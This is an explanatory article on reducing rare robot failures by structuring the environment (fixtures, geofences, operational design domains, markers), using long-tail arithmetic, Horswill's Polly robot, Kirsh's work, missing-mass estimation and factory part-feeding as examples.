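# Structuring the environment to reduce rare robot failures

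## Changing the surroundings instead of the robot

Structuring the environment means changing or restricting a machine's surroundings so that the machine meets fewer kinds of situations. Factories have relied on it for about as long as they have had robots. Engineers bolt an arm to the floor, a conveyor brings every part to the same place, and a fence keeps people out of reach, so the arm can repeat one stored movement thousands of times. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an International Federation of Robotics count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of autonomous robots for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the large majority of such machines still follow scripted or remotely operated routines.

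The other approach is to leave the surroundings alone and build a robot that copes with them, as much current research does. Companies train a policy (the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) on data from as many places as they can. Both approaches address the problem that a robot can work well in a demonstration and still fail often in use.

### One arm, two rooms

A robot arm that picks identical boxes from a marked spot on a table, always under the same lamp, might drop one box in a thousand after some adjustment. If the same arm had to clear a kitchen counter, it would encounter a wet glass, a split bag of flour, a fork half under a tea towel, and a child's hand reaching for the same cup. A household may see a split flour bag only once a year, but there are so many situations like this that at least one occurs most days. These situations, which are each rare but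 together make up a large share of failures, are called the long tail.

The box-picking figure says very little about the kitchen, and it helps to write down why. A success rate is an average over situations. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the arm's work, and the arm succeeds in it with probability $s_i$, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Moving the arm changes the shares. Situations that never occurred at the marked spot now occur, and the box trials did not measure $s_i$ for any of them.

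As an invented example, suppose 60% of the things on the counter are as easy as the boxes. The other 40% divide into 400 types of awkward case, each of which comes up once in a thousand picks, and the arm succeeds half the time on each type. Then $R = 0.6 \times 0.999 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or about 80%. Each type causes only one failure in 2,000 picks, which an engineer could easily miss in a week of tests, but together they cause one failure in every five picks. If the tail is heavy, fixing cases one at a time lowers that total only slowly.

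In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, explains the same thing with lottery tickets. A million Powerball tickets will probably include no million-dollar winner, so anyone who learned the payouts from those tickets would miss the prizes that matter most. He also argues that the tail contains unusual combinations of ordinary objects as well as strange objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait and go, but if a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign. Any decent training set has people, poles and stop signs in it, but the difficulty comes from how they are combined, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

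Published figures for real robots also support this, though none comes from a clean comparison. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. They could give no figure for kitchens because they found no robot that could run the dishwasher, put things away and also clear the surfaces. More recently, the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes where they had not trained. The robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to the company's own September 2026 results, reported by Market Business News.

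Not all of the gap between 99% and 56% is due to the surroundings, because the robots and tasks also differ. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and long chores are hard in any setting. If each of twenty steps goes right 97% of the time, with no chance to recover, all twenty go right only 54% of the time. Laundry folding allows a narrower comparison. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on t-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, reports 99.4%. Rivière and Denain, who collected these numbers, note that DYNA's commercial work covers only simple, uniform items. A laundry that accepts only napkins and towels keeps out most of the rare cases that the robot would otherwise have to handle.

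*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that even small shifts a person might not notice may take a policy beyond what its training data supports.

### A demonstration and dependable use

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Dependable use requires a known failure rate over thousands of repetitions, under whatever conditions the customer has. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* says an 80% success rate makes "a great demo video". Warehouses measure success in rates like 99% and 99.9%. At a thousand picks a day, an 80% success rate means 200 failures, 99% means ten and 99.9% means one, and somebody has to walk over and deal with each failure.

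Practice in simulation can widen the gap. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, uses the term "blind gymnast" for a robot that has rehearsed a routine until it looks superb but crashes when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* gives this as the reason robots' athletic feats reveal little about their usefulness. Test design can also hide the problem. *π0.5* (2025) acknowledges that researchers commonly test such policies in surroundings that match the training data. Its own experiments all took place in unfamiliar settings, including three real homes.

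Figure's pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, falls somewhere between a demonstration and dependable use. Its humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, which held them in a known position and orientation while an ordinary industrial robot welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts over 1,250 hours, far more work than a video clip would show. But in April 2025, after Figure's chief executive had spoken of a "fleet", a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task.

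The pilot aimed for 99% accurate loading per shift and no shifts in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. Figure did not publish how the robots performed against these goals, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). At the pilot's average of 72 parts an hour, even 99% accuracy would leave about seven bad placements in a ten-hour shift. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, although the usual argument for humanoids is that they fit into spaces made for people.

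### Five ways to structure an environment

1. Exclude places or conditions. A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle or robot may not cross by itself; food-delivery robots and drones work only inside small zones in a handful of cities.
2. Standardize objects. The welding fixture at Spartanburg does this, since it presents every sheet to the welding robot in the same position.
3. Add information. A fiducial marker is a printed code at a known place that tells a robot where it is, like the floor codes that guide Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots.
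4. Separate people from machines. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks and stows warehouse goods, works in a zone without people.
5. Replace a physical or visual interface with defined commands. An API is a documented set of commands through which one program uses another; with an elevator API, a robot can request a floor without finding and pressing a button.

In the formula above, exclusion sets some of the shares $p_i$ to zero. A fixture concentrates the work in a few situations that engineers have tested thoroughly. A marker leaves the situations as they are and raises $s_i$, the chance of success in each, because the robot no longer has to work out its position from the look of a corridor. An API removes whole steps of seeing and touching, which can be slow. Rivière and Denain found that two research robots that operated elevators physically took at least five times as long as a person.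 Fences keep people's unpredictable movements out of the robot's work, and they also reduce the harm a failure can do. A crate dropped behind a fence breaks the goods but injures nobody, even if the arm drops as many crates as before.

Developers of automated vehicles exclude situations by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as place, road type, speed, weather and time of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering body SAE and allows an ODD to require that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* advises developers to consider restricting the ODD further if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within it. The vehicle must also detect when it is outside these conditions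 and then reach a safe state, by itself or by handing control to a driver, according to the same guidance. A geofence cannot meet these requirements because it only limits where the car drives and does not respond to changes such as fog inside the boundary.

The roboticist Ian Horswill called the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat. Developers can enlarge a robot's habitat, or they can alter a place until it falls inside the habitat the robot already has. The idea also applies to people. *Lifeworld Analysis*, which Horswill wrote with Philip Agre, recounts an argument that organizations thrive despite their members' limits because they surround each person with enough structure for that person's decisions to be good enough.

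Training a robot on more varied surroundings helps, up to a point. Physical Intelligence trained a version of its π0.5 model without the data from stationary robots in many other homes. The robot's instruction-following rate fell from 86% to 66% on familiar cases and from 94% to 33% on unfamiliar ones. The varied data therefore helped most in new situations, which is encouraging for anyone worried about rare cases. Figure's 56% success rate came from a similar effort, and a version of its model trained without the company's human-behaviour data succeeded 9% of the time. The companies reported these figures themselves, and neither company's success rates are close to what warehouse operators expect.

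### Two questions, and the evidence for them

Barriers and markers cost money, but the larger drawback of structuring the environment to reduce rare failures may be the work the robot can no longer do. A delivery service that covers only one district, for example, cannot serve the rest of the city. Some places are also hard to structure. Rivière and Denain think a warehouse can tolerate a robot that does not adapt to new settings, because the owner can design the building around it, while a construction site changes every day and a family will not retrain its robot whenever it buys new pans.

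Digital environments differ in how structured they already are. A software agent that uses an API sends defined commands and receives replies in a documented form, much as a robot receives a part in a fixture. But many programs offer people a GUI, the screen of windows, buttons and text, and an agent that works through it has to find the right button even after a designer moves it. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. Like a fence, a sandbox may limit the damage from a mistake without making the mistake less likely.

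Four kinds of evidence are relevant to these questions. One is theory, which can show why we might expect structure to help, and under what assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in a real building.

Experiments can show which change to a scene does harm if they change one thing at a time. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, ran policies 30 times in one fixed physical scene, then 15 times with a different-looking target object and 15 times with the objects moved. In the unchanged cluttered scene, one policy finished the task safely in 26 of 30 runs. However, thirty runs are far too few to distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, a difference that matters to warehouses.

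*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) measured the effect of clutter by sorting trials of a picking task according to how many other objects were close to the target. Every policy's success rate was over 50% lower with five or more nearby objects than with none. A modular planning system did nearly twice as well as the best general-purpose policy, but it also got much worse with clutter. In the most crowded scenes, reaching for the wrong object explained almost the entire drop, which suggests that clearing the table would help mainly by making the target easier to identify. Sorting trials afterwards gives weaker evidence than adding objects to an otherwise identical scene, since crowded scenes may be harder in other ways.

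Deployment records give failure rates for the mix of situations customers actually face, if someone counts both failures and attempts. Often nobody publishes both. Figure released the number of parts its robots loaded but not the number they misplaced. Rivière and Denain had no official figures for underwater inspection robots, so they inferred reliability "well above 99%" from several years of commercial use. That inference is reasonable but imprecise, because a customer might keep a fairly unreliable robot if the alternative is sending down a diver.

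Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating rates because they usually don't count the uneventful hours. They are useful for revealing hazards that nobody had listed, including some that involve many machines at once. Koopman asks what happens when a power outage confuses many robotaxis and they all call the same remote staff for help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many machines fail at the same time. Testing a single car would not reveal this hazard, however many miles it drove.

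## Why a restricted environment can have fewer rare failures

If a designer knows that a building will always have some property, such as a plain carpet, the robot can rely on that property. This lets a simpler robot work well in that building, but it may fail in buildings that lack the property. Horswill worked out both effects for Polly, a camera-guided robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory in the early 1990s. In *Polly*, Horswill (1993) estimates that an equivalent robot would have cost about $10,000. Polly's control program had less than a thousand lines, and the part that steered the robot ran for hundreds of hours.

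### What the carpet let Polly leave out

Polly had to turn toward whichever side had more free floor. A common way to find free floor was to match edges and other features between pictures from two cameras. A program calculated each feature's distance from how far it shifted, then marked the parts of the floor with nothing on them as free. The matching took a lot of computation. This carpet also looked completely plain from a distance, so the program had no features to match and could not measure distances to the floor.

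A programmer can fill that gap by treating any blank region as flat ground. Horswill points out in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* that the two-camera method then also relies on an assumption about offices, even though it looks general. If a blank surface ended in a sheer drop, the program would treat the drop as solid floor. He adds that designers can easily miss such assumptions because they may unconsciously choose test scenes that satisfy them.

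Polly used the carpet's blankness to find open floor. Its program scanned each column of the picture from the bottom up until it reached a pixel with texture, meaning a sharp change in brightness. A tall blank column meant a lot of open carpet in that direction, so the robot steered toward the tallest columns. It repeated this fifteen times a second on pictures of only 64 by 48 pixels.

Column height can replace distance because points on the floor appear higher in the image the farther away they are. If a level camera with focal length $f$ sits at height $h$, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ below the horizon. Horswill proves that the same ordering holds for a camera that tilts downward. The robot only has to compare left with right, so it can use any measure that rises with distance, even if that measure does not give distances in metres.

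The ordering also requires obstacles to rest squarely on the floor. A pyramid on its base is fine. If it were balanced on its point, the upper part would jut out toward the robot, and the program would place it farther away than it is.

Horswill calls two mechanisms conditionally equivalent, given a constraint $C$, if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies $C$. He starts from a general mechanism $g$ and simplifies it in steps until he reaches the specialized mechanism $s$. Each step preserves the behaviour only under some constraint $C_i$. If $H_g$ and $H_s$ are the habitats of the two mechanisms, then

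$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

The right-hand side is the set of places where the derivation guarantees that the simple robot works. Each new constraint shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. The formula has $\supseteq$ instead of an equals sign because the robot may also work outside this set, for instance if a constraint was stricter than necessary.

| Assumption about the building | What Polly could leave out | Failures Horswill reported |
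|---|---|---|
| The carpet is plain and obstacles are not | General recognition of obstacles | Shiny floor, strong shadows, seams between carpets |
| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Measuring distance with two cameras | None |
| Corridors connect the rooms | Planning a path through open space | Confusion about its location in cluttered open areas |
| The corridors form a grid | Searching for a route | None |
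| Landmarks look the same on each visit | General recognition of places | Moved chairs and water bottles, people in the way |

The steering worked on every floor Horswill tried in the building except the ninth, where the robot, Polly, braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. Place recognition was less reliable. Polly recognized the kitchen in ten out of ten trials heading east and eight out of ten heading west. After somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, Polly failed completely to recognize the kitchen when heading west.

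Most of the steering failures were false alarms. Reflections, shadows and carpet seams put texture where the program assumed there was none, so the robot stopped for obstacles that did not exist. Missing a real obstacle is more dangerous. During tests at Brown University, in some places the boundary between floor and wall was too faint for the program to detect.

Because Horswill matched each assumption to one simplification, an engineer can work out what to change for a new building. If the carpet is patterned but has a distinctive colour, a colour detector can replace the texture detector, and the rest of the steering program can stay. The engineer could also keep the program and lay a plain carpet. Horswill did not try this because he wanted to show that Polly could work in an unmodified building. Polly therefore supports altering the surroundings only indirectly, by showing that regular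 surroundings can make a very simple robot useful. The evidence for that is Horswill's own account, which has no measured failure rate.

### Changing the task and keeping the skill

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh looks at the same choice in animals and people. He says a creature that fits its surroundings badly can change itself, move away, or change the surroundings. Legs that are very fast on flat ground are unlikely to be as good on rocks, but an animal that clears a path through the rocks can use the legs it already has.

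To define such changes, Kirsh describes a task as a directed graph. Each node is a state where the creature must choose, and each link is an action that leads to another state. The description also includes the starting states, the states that count as success, a consequence function that gives the result of each action, and a measure of the resources used, such as time or energy. For a bird building a nest, a state might be a half-finished wall and a twig in the beak. The bird can place the twig, drop it, or put it aside for later. Its skill is a procedure for choosing among these links, and that procedure stays the same when a change in the environment changes the graph.

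One option is to remove starting states, which Kirsh calls "Just Say No". A beaver that skips a difficult stream and dams an easy one improves both its average and its worst result without becoming a better builder. Similarly, an automated car can improve its results without driving better if its operational design domain excludes fog and it stays parked in those conditions. Avoiding difficult states can also mean losing opportunities. In Kirsh's example, a male that backs away from stronger rivals avoids injury but gives up the chance of more mates.

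Tools change the available actions. New Caledonian crows make hooks and probes to get insects out of holes they could not otherwise search, and an API similarly changes the actions available to a software agent. Tools also add decisions. A chimpanzee with a stone hammer can crack harder nuts, but it now has to work out which nuts need the hammer and look after the hammer itself. Adding structure can therefore increase the number of situations an animal or agent faces, even when it shortens the route to the goal.

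Kirsh's example of changed consequences is scouting ahead. A lion that attacks a herd from the more promising side has an expected payoff of 4.5. If it first climbs a hill to see where the large and small animals are, the expected payoff rises to 5, so the climb is worthwhile as long as the effort reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. The climb moves nothing on the plain, and an engineer would probably call it sensing. A raised rim around a table is a more physical example, because a cup that the robot knocks will stop at the rim instead of falling.

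A task can also become easier while its graph stays the same. In the game of fifteen, two players take turns picking cards numbered one to nine, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, the game becomes tic-tac-toe. The possible moves and wins are unchanged, but the players can look for a line instead of doing sums. A fiducial marker helps a robot in much the same way.

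Kirsh argues from examples and does not measure failure rates. He also warns that a change to the environment can help with one task and do harm elsewhere. For example, an animal that leaves a good nutcracking stone in a handy place saves itself a search, but the stone may alert predators.

### Keeping the surroundings predictable

Polly's trouble with the water bottles came from something that changed after Horswill set the robot up. Hammond and Converse (1991) address this problem in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, where they propose that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities in the world as well as discover them. Learning researchers had usually assumed that agents discover regularities. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) sorted these regularities into classes, gave strategies for strengthening each,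 and discussed what an agent trades away when it optimizes for stability.

For example, a cook who expects clean glasses in the cupboard does not have to search the kitchen, but glasses scatter, so somebody has to put them back. Kirsh connects this habit of putting things back to rare failures. Practice prepares an agent for familiar situations, but some new situations will always look like old ones, and the agent will respond to them in the old way, sometimes with bad results. Maintenance makes such situations less likely. It has to continue, because Kirsh expects altered surroundings to drift back toward their original state once the creature that altered them is gone.

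*Lifeworld Analysis* describes how hospitals do this with germs, which nobody can see. Staff regularly disinfect every surface instead of trying to judge which ones are contaminated. They assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin, so they can decide by looking at the wrapper or the bin. These routines take constant work, much of it unnecessary on any given day. For example, a hospital that briefly had no patients would still disinfect its bathrooms.

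The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls building an environment around a machine's limited abilities "enveloping." His standard example in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) is the dishwasher. Engineers put racks and water jets in a closed box, where a simple machine washes dishes very well, so nobody needed a humanoid that could stand at a sink and scrub. Floridi also worries that people will end up adapting their lives to what machines need.

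Even a dishwasher requires people to adapt by scraping the plates, loading the racks so that water reaches everything, and keeping wooden spoons out. Someone still has to wash a pan with burnt cheese by hand. So some of the rare, difficult cases have moved from the machine to its owner. This may be worthwhile, but counting only the machine's failures overstates the benefit.

Scott Robbins, another philosopher, argues in *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020) that people can safely use a machine whose internal reasoning they do not understand if they put a suitable envelope around it. To do that, they must first know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. This is easy for a dishwasher, because the inputs are dishes, water and detergent, the function is cleaning, and the boundary is the door.

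Identifying these assumptions is much harder for an arm that runs a learned policy. The policy's input is everything the camera records, including the lamp, the shadows and a poster on the far wall, though its developer may think of it as a picture of a box. If the policy depends on the poster, a good fixture for the box will not prevent failures caused by changes to the poster. Horswill could list Polly's assumptions because he had written the program himself, but developers have to discover a learned policy's assumptions by changing the scene and seeing when the policy fails.

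### Why fixing cases one at a time is slow

These accounts explain how structure can help, but not how much. Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) explains why it may help a lot. Many developers of automated vehicles drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. Koopman argues that this approach may never make the vehicles acceptably safe if the long tail of rare events is heavy enough to account for most of the surprises.

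Suppose, as an invented example, that a car can meet 100,000 types of hazard it cannot handle, and that it meets each type once in 10 million miles on average. All types together then produce

$$\frac{100{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100}$$

surprises per mile, or one every 100 miles. If engineers find and perfectly fix 1,000 types, 99,000 remain, and the car meets a surprise every 101 miles. A thousand successful repairs have bought one extra mile.

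Suppose that 90% of the original types can occur only under one condition, such as darkness, and that the operator stops driving at night. The other 10,000 types still occur at their old rate, so the car meets one surprise every 1,000 miles. The restriction may also add a hazard. For instance, cars might have to stop in awkward places at sunset, causing a new kind of surprise once every 2,000 miles. The total is $1/1{,}000 + 1/2{,}000$ per mile, or one surprise about every 667 miles.

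| What the developers do | Hazard types left | Miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 |
| Fix 1,000 types | 99,000 | 101 |
| Exclude a condition shared by 90% of types | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Exclude it, but add one new hazard | 10,001 | 667 |

We can use the same numbers to estimate how far the cars would have to drive to match the restriction through fixes alone. If engineers fix each type of surprise the first time it appears, the share of types left after $T$ miles is about $e^{-T/10{,}000{,}000}$. The first 1,000 fixes take about 100,000 miles. Cutting the surprise rate by half takes 6.9 million miles, and reaching one surprise per 1,000 miles takes 23 million. An operator who stops driving at night reaches that rate immediately but can't serve night-time customers.

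The result depends on the heavy tail. If there were just ten types of hazard, each coming up once in 1,000 miles, the car would again meet a surprise every 100 miles at first. After 3,000 miles of driving and fixing, only about 5% of the original risk would remain, and the car would go about 2,000 miles between surprises. A developer with this kind of problem should probably just fix the hazards as they appear rather than restrict the environment. Both cars meet about one surprise in their first 100 miles, so engineers can tell them apart only by checking whether the surprises repeat.

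Koopman's argument is weaker if one repair covers many types of surprise. Engineers who teach a car to recognize one person in a chicken costume may also have helped it recognize people in other costumes. If each of the 1,000 repairs covered a random 100 of the 100,000 types, with some overlap, about 37% of the types would remain. The car would then go 272 miles between surprises, instead of 101 if each repair covered only one type. Koopman recommends generalizing from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations. He also wants cars to detect when they have met something new, so that they can stay safe without identifying it. Physical Intelligence's gains from more varied training data suggest that learned policies do generalize to some extent. The arithmetic is therefore a reason not to rely on fixing isolated cases, but it doesn't show how much broad training could help.

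Excluding the shared condition removes 0.009 surprises per mile, or about one every 111 miles. If the restriction causes new hazards more often than that, the car ends up worse off. This comparison treats all surprises as equally bad, but one new hazard that stops a hundred cars together may do more harm than many that each stop one car.

### Estimating hazards that nobody has met

Developers have a log of what has happened so far, not a list of 100,000 hazard types with a rate for each. They want to know the total probability of all the kinds of event that aren't yet in the log, which statisticians call the missing mass.

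There is a surprisingly simple estimate for it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a log contains $n$ events, and $N_1$ types appear in it exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

The reason is that an event whose type appears only once in the log would have been new if we had seen all the other events first. Such events make up a share $N_1/n$ of the log, so $N_1/n$ is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

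In the example above, the car meets about 1,000 surprises in its first 100,000 miles, and about 990 types appear exactly once. The estimate is therefore that 99% of future surprises will be of types nobody has seen, which agrees with the tiny improvement from fixing the first 1,000. The developers could calculate this from the log alone, without knowing that there were 100,000 types.

The Good-Turing estimate is much less informative when the missing mass is small. Suppose a robot has logged 10,000 events and every type has appeared at least twice. The estimate is then zero. The true figure might be one in 100,000 or one in a million, and zero is very close to both in absolute terms. But the robot would meet new events ten times as often in the first case as in the second. If new events can injure people, that difference matters, so we need an estimate with a small relative error.

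Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2019) that for any method of estimating the missing mass from independent observations, there are distributions for which the relative error does not shrink toward zero as the number of observations grows. Their proof uses variants of a geometric distribution, in which each type is rarer than the last by a roughly constant factor. Some of these variants have substantially different missing masses but are hard to tell apart from a sample.

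An analyst can avoid this result only by making an assumption about the distribution. For example, the Good-Turing estimate does become accurate in relative terms if the rare types follow a sufficiently regular heavy-tailed pattern. A car whose surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution keeps meeting new ones, so its developers can estimate how many are left. A restriction that works well makes the robot safer, but it also makes new surprises so scarce that developers can learn little from the log alone about the ones that remain.

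### What control of the environment can add

Mossel and Ohannessian show that certain assumptions about probability distributions are necessary, but their theorem does not establish that a controlled environment satisfies them. Showing that a fence or fixture makes an assumption true takes a separate argument about the particular place.

A packing cell might handle 50 types of part, with a production schedule that guarantees that each type makes up at least one in 1,000 arrivals, in random order. After 10,000 arrivals, the probability that the robot has still not met some type is at most $50 \times 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.2%. This conclusion depends on the closed list of parts and the minimum frequency, which the log alone could not establish. The factory knows both because it controls what enters the cell.

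The minimum frequency matters because, without it, engineers can't tell from a long log in which one of the 50 parts never appears whether that part arrives one time in 100,000 or one in a million. But they know the part exists, so they can put it in the cell a hundred times on purpose instead of waiting for it. This is probably the most valuable thing about a closed list. An open road can present hazards that nobody has thought of, and engineers can't stage those in advance.

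Controlling the environment also reduces the number of combinations of conditions a robot can face. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions might affect a robot, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the lamp is on and whether a person is within reach. They can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways. If the engineers hold 12 of the conditions fixed, only $2^8 = 256$ combinations remain. At one minute per trial, testing every combination once would take about two years with all 20 conditions free to vary and a little over four hours with 12 fixed.

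These counts don't measure how often the robot fails. Most of the million combinations might be harmless, or so rare that they never occur in the robot's lifetime. The 12 fixed conditions might also be the ones that were easy to fix, while the failures come from the other eight. The robot will then fail as often as before, but the engineers will find this out sooner because they can now test every remaining combination.

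A list of parts or conditions includes only what somebody thought of. The 50 part types do not include a worn gripper pad, a loose label or a bird in the building. To justify the claim that nothing else can enter the cell, engineers have to inspect the gate, ask who has a key and find out what suppliers may change without notice. This is ordinary inspection work, and the resulting claim can be much more convincing than a similar one about a city street, because the cell is small and has an owner.

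### Where the argument fails

A restriction can remove common cases and leave the rare ones. The effect on the overall success rate may then be the opposite of what the designer wanted, because the remaining cases make up a larger share of the work. In the invented kitchen from earlier, 60% of the items were easy and the arm succeeded about 80% of the time overall. If the owner starts putting away half of the easy items, the new rate is

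$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.999 + 0.4 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

The arm is no worse at handling any item, and it drops the same number of awkward items per day as before, but it does less useful work. The same would happen with cars if an operator excluded quiet suburban streets and kept the busy centre. In the 100,000-hazard example, the benefit came entirely from the assumption that 90% of the rare types shared one condition that could be excluded. Real hazards may share no such condition, or the developers may not know which condition it is.

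A robot can also end up outside its restricted environment. If the car in that example still drives in the excluded condition for 5% of its miles, the excluded types add 0.00045 surprises per mile, and the distance between surprises falls from 1,000 miles to about 690. It could fall further if the developers had stopped preparing the car for the dark because they never expected it to drive in those conditions. Robotaxis can also have incidents inside their permitted area.

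Rare lapses in individual conditions add up. If each of the 12 fixed conditions in the packing cell holds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 hold together only 98.8% of the time. In the other 1.2%, the robot is in one of the million combinations that the engineers had decided not to test. At 1,000 picks a day, that is about 12 picks.

Conditions that the restrictions were meant to exclude can still leak in and cause failures, and successful tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot has a failure rate $p$, the chance that it completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^{3{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 0.001$. So after zero failures in 3,000 trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without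 a failure.

This bound applies only to the conditions in the trials, in the proportions tested. If 1.2% of real use falls outside those conditions, the tests put no limit on the failure rate there. In the worst case, the robot always fails in that 1.2%, and the overall bound is about $0.988 \times 0.001 + 0.012$, or one failure in 77. The real rate is probably much lower, but the 3,000 trials cannot establish that. More trials under the same conditions would hardly help, because nearly all of the bound now comes from the untested 1.2%. The engineers would do better to keep real use within the tested conditions or deliberately test outside them.

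Conditions can drift even if the boundary holds. A supplier changes the shine of a box, a lamp grows dim, or floor markings wear away under the wheels. These changes can be so gradual from day to day that people may not notice the robot has left the conditions it was tested in. Horswill found that if a chair was in view when he photographed a landmark for Polly, the chair had to stay in the same place and orientation until he took a new picture. The operator of a structured environment similarly has to either keep restoring the original conditions or test the robot again in the new ones.

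## Factory fixtures and experiments that vary a robot's surroundings

Factories keep a robot's conditions constant mostly with shaped pieces of metal. In an invented but ordinary example, a robot pushes steel pins into holes in pump housings. Each pin has a head at one end, like a nail, and the pins arrive loose in a bin. Describing where a rigid object is takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, which engineers call its six degrees of freedom. A pin in the bin could have almost any value for all six, but simple equipment fixes every one that matters before the robot grips the pin.

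### From a bin of loose pins to a finished joint

A worker tips the pins into a vibrating bowl with a narrow track that winds up the inside of its wall. The vibration moves the pins up the track, and a low blade knocks down any pin that lies on top of another. The track then opens into a slot that is wider than a pin's shank but narrower than its head, so the pins drop through and hang by their heads. Pins that miss the slot fall back into the bowl and climb again. This removes uncertainty about the pins' orientation, except for rotation around the pin's axis, which makes no difference for a round pin. At the end of the track, a gate lets one pin at a time into a small socket, so the robot always finds the next pin in the same place.

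Many bowl feeders drop wrongly oriented parts back into the bowl instead of turning them over, so the robot receives only parts that are the right way up. If one part in four climbs the track the right way up, the feeder delivers parts at a quarter of the rate at which they climb, so it has to run longer.

The housing is too big for a bowl, so it goes into a fixture built on the 3-2-1 rule. Three supports under the base stop the housing from moving down or tilting in either direction. Two pins along one side stop it from sliding sideways or turning on the supports, and one pin at the end stops it from sliding lengthwise. Each contact removes one degree of freedom, so the six together fix the housing's position and orientation. Contacts can only push, so a clamp presses the housing against all six.

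Adding a fourth support under the base of a housing can make its position less certain, because small flaws in the casting may change which three supports it rests on. A four-legged table rocks on an uneven floor for a similar reason.

Spacing the contacts farther apart also reduces the error caused by debris. Suppose the two side pins are 200 mm apart and a metal chip 0.1 mm thick gets between one of them and the housing. The housing turns slightly, and a hole 300 mm from the clean pin moves by $300 \times 0.1/200 = 0.15$ mm. If the pins were 20 mm apart, the same chip would move the hole by 1.5 mm.

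The pin and the hole are now within perhaps half a millimetre of the positions in the robot's program. But the hole may be only a few hundredths of a millimetre wider than the pin, so a straight push would often land the pin on the rim. Machinists therefore cut a sloping edge, called a chamfer, around the hole and another around the tip of the pin. If the slopes are 1 mm and 0.5 mm wide, they will still push the pin toward the centre when it is off by up to about 1.5 mm.

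A chamfer can guide a pin into its hole only if something gives way, because a stiff arm would just press harder against the slope. A compliant wrist puts springs or rubber between the arm and the gripper. In the 1970s, engineers at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts developed a version called the remote centre compliance, which needs no sensors or software. It makes the pin move as if held by its tip, so when the chamfer pushes on the tip, the pin shifts sideways and stays upright. If the wrist flexed near the top of the pin instead, the same push would tilt it, and a tilted pin can touch opposite sides of the hole and jam.

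Each piece of equipment only has to reduce the error to what the next one can tolerate. The feeder can be off by a few tenths of a millimetre because the chamfer will correct that, and an ordinary robot is sufficient.

Engineers can also redesign the product. Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, who developed the best-known method of design for assembly, ask whether each part has to move relative to the parts already in place, be made of a different material, or be separate to allow assembly or disassembly. If none of these applies, the designer should try to merge the part with its neighbour. The remaining parts should go in from above where possible, and they should be either symmetrical or asymmetrical enough for a notch in the track to sort them.

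Merging parts leaves fewer assembly steps that can fail. If a product needs 20 insertions and each works 99.9% of the time, about 20 in every 1,000 products will have a failed insertion. If merging parts cuts the number of insertions to eight, that falls to about eight in every 1,000 without any improvement in the robot.

Rare failures can still happen, such as when a bent pin blocks the slot or a batch arrives slightly too thick. Many of these now stop the feeder instead of the robot, and a technician has to clear the jam. A feeder also suits only the part it was made for, so a longer pin may require a new track.

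Physical Intelligence wants robots to work in environments that haven't been prepared for them, but the company says in its article on *π0.5* that methods that generalize only weakly can be very successful if the robot never leaves one building and its objects have predetermined locations.

### Releasing the fixed conditions one at a time

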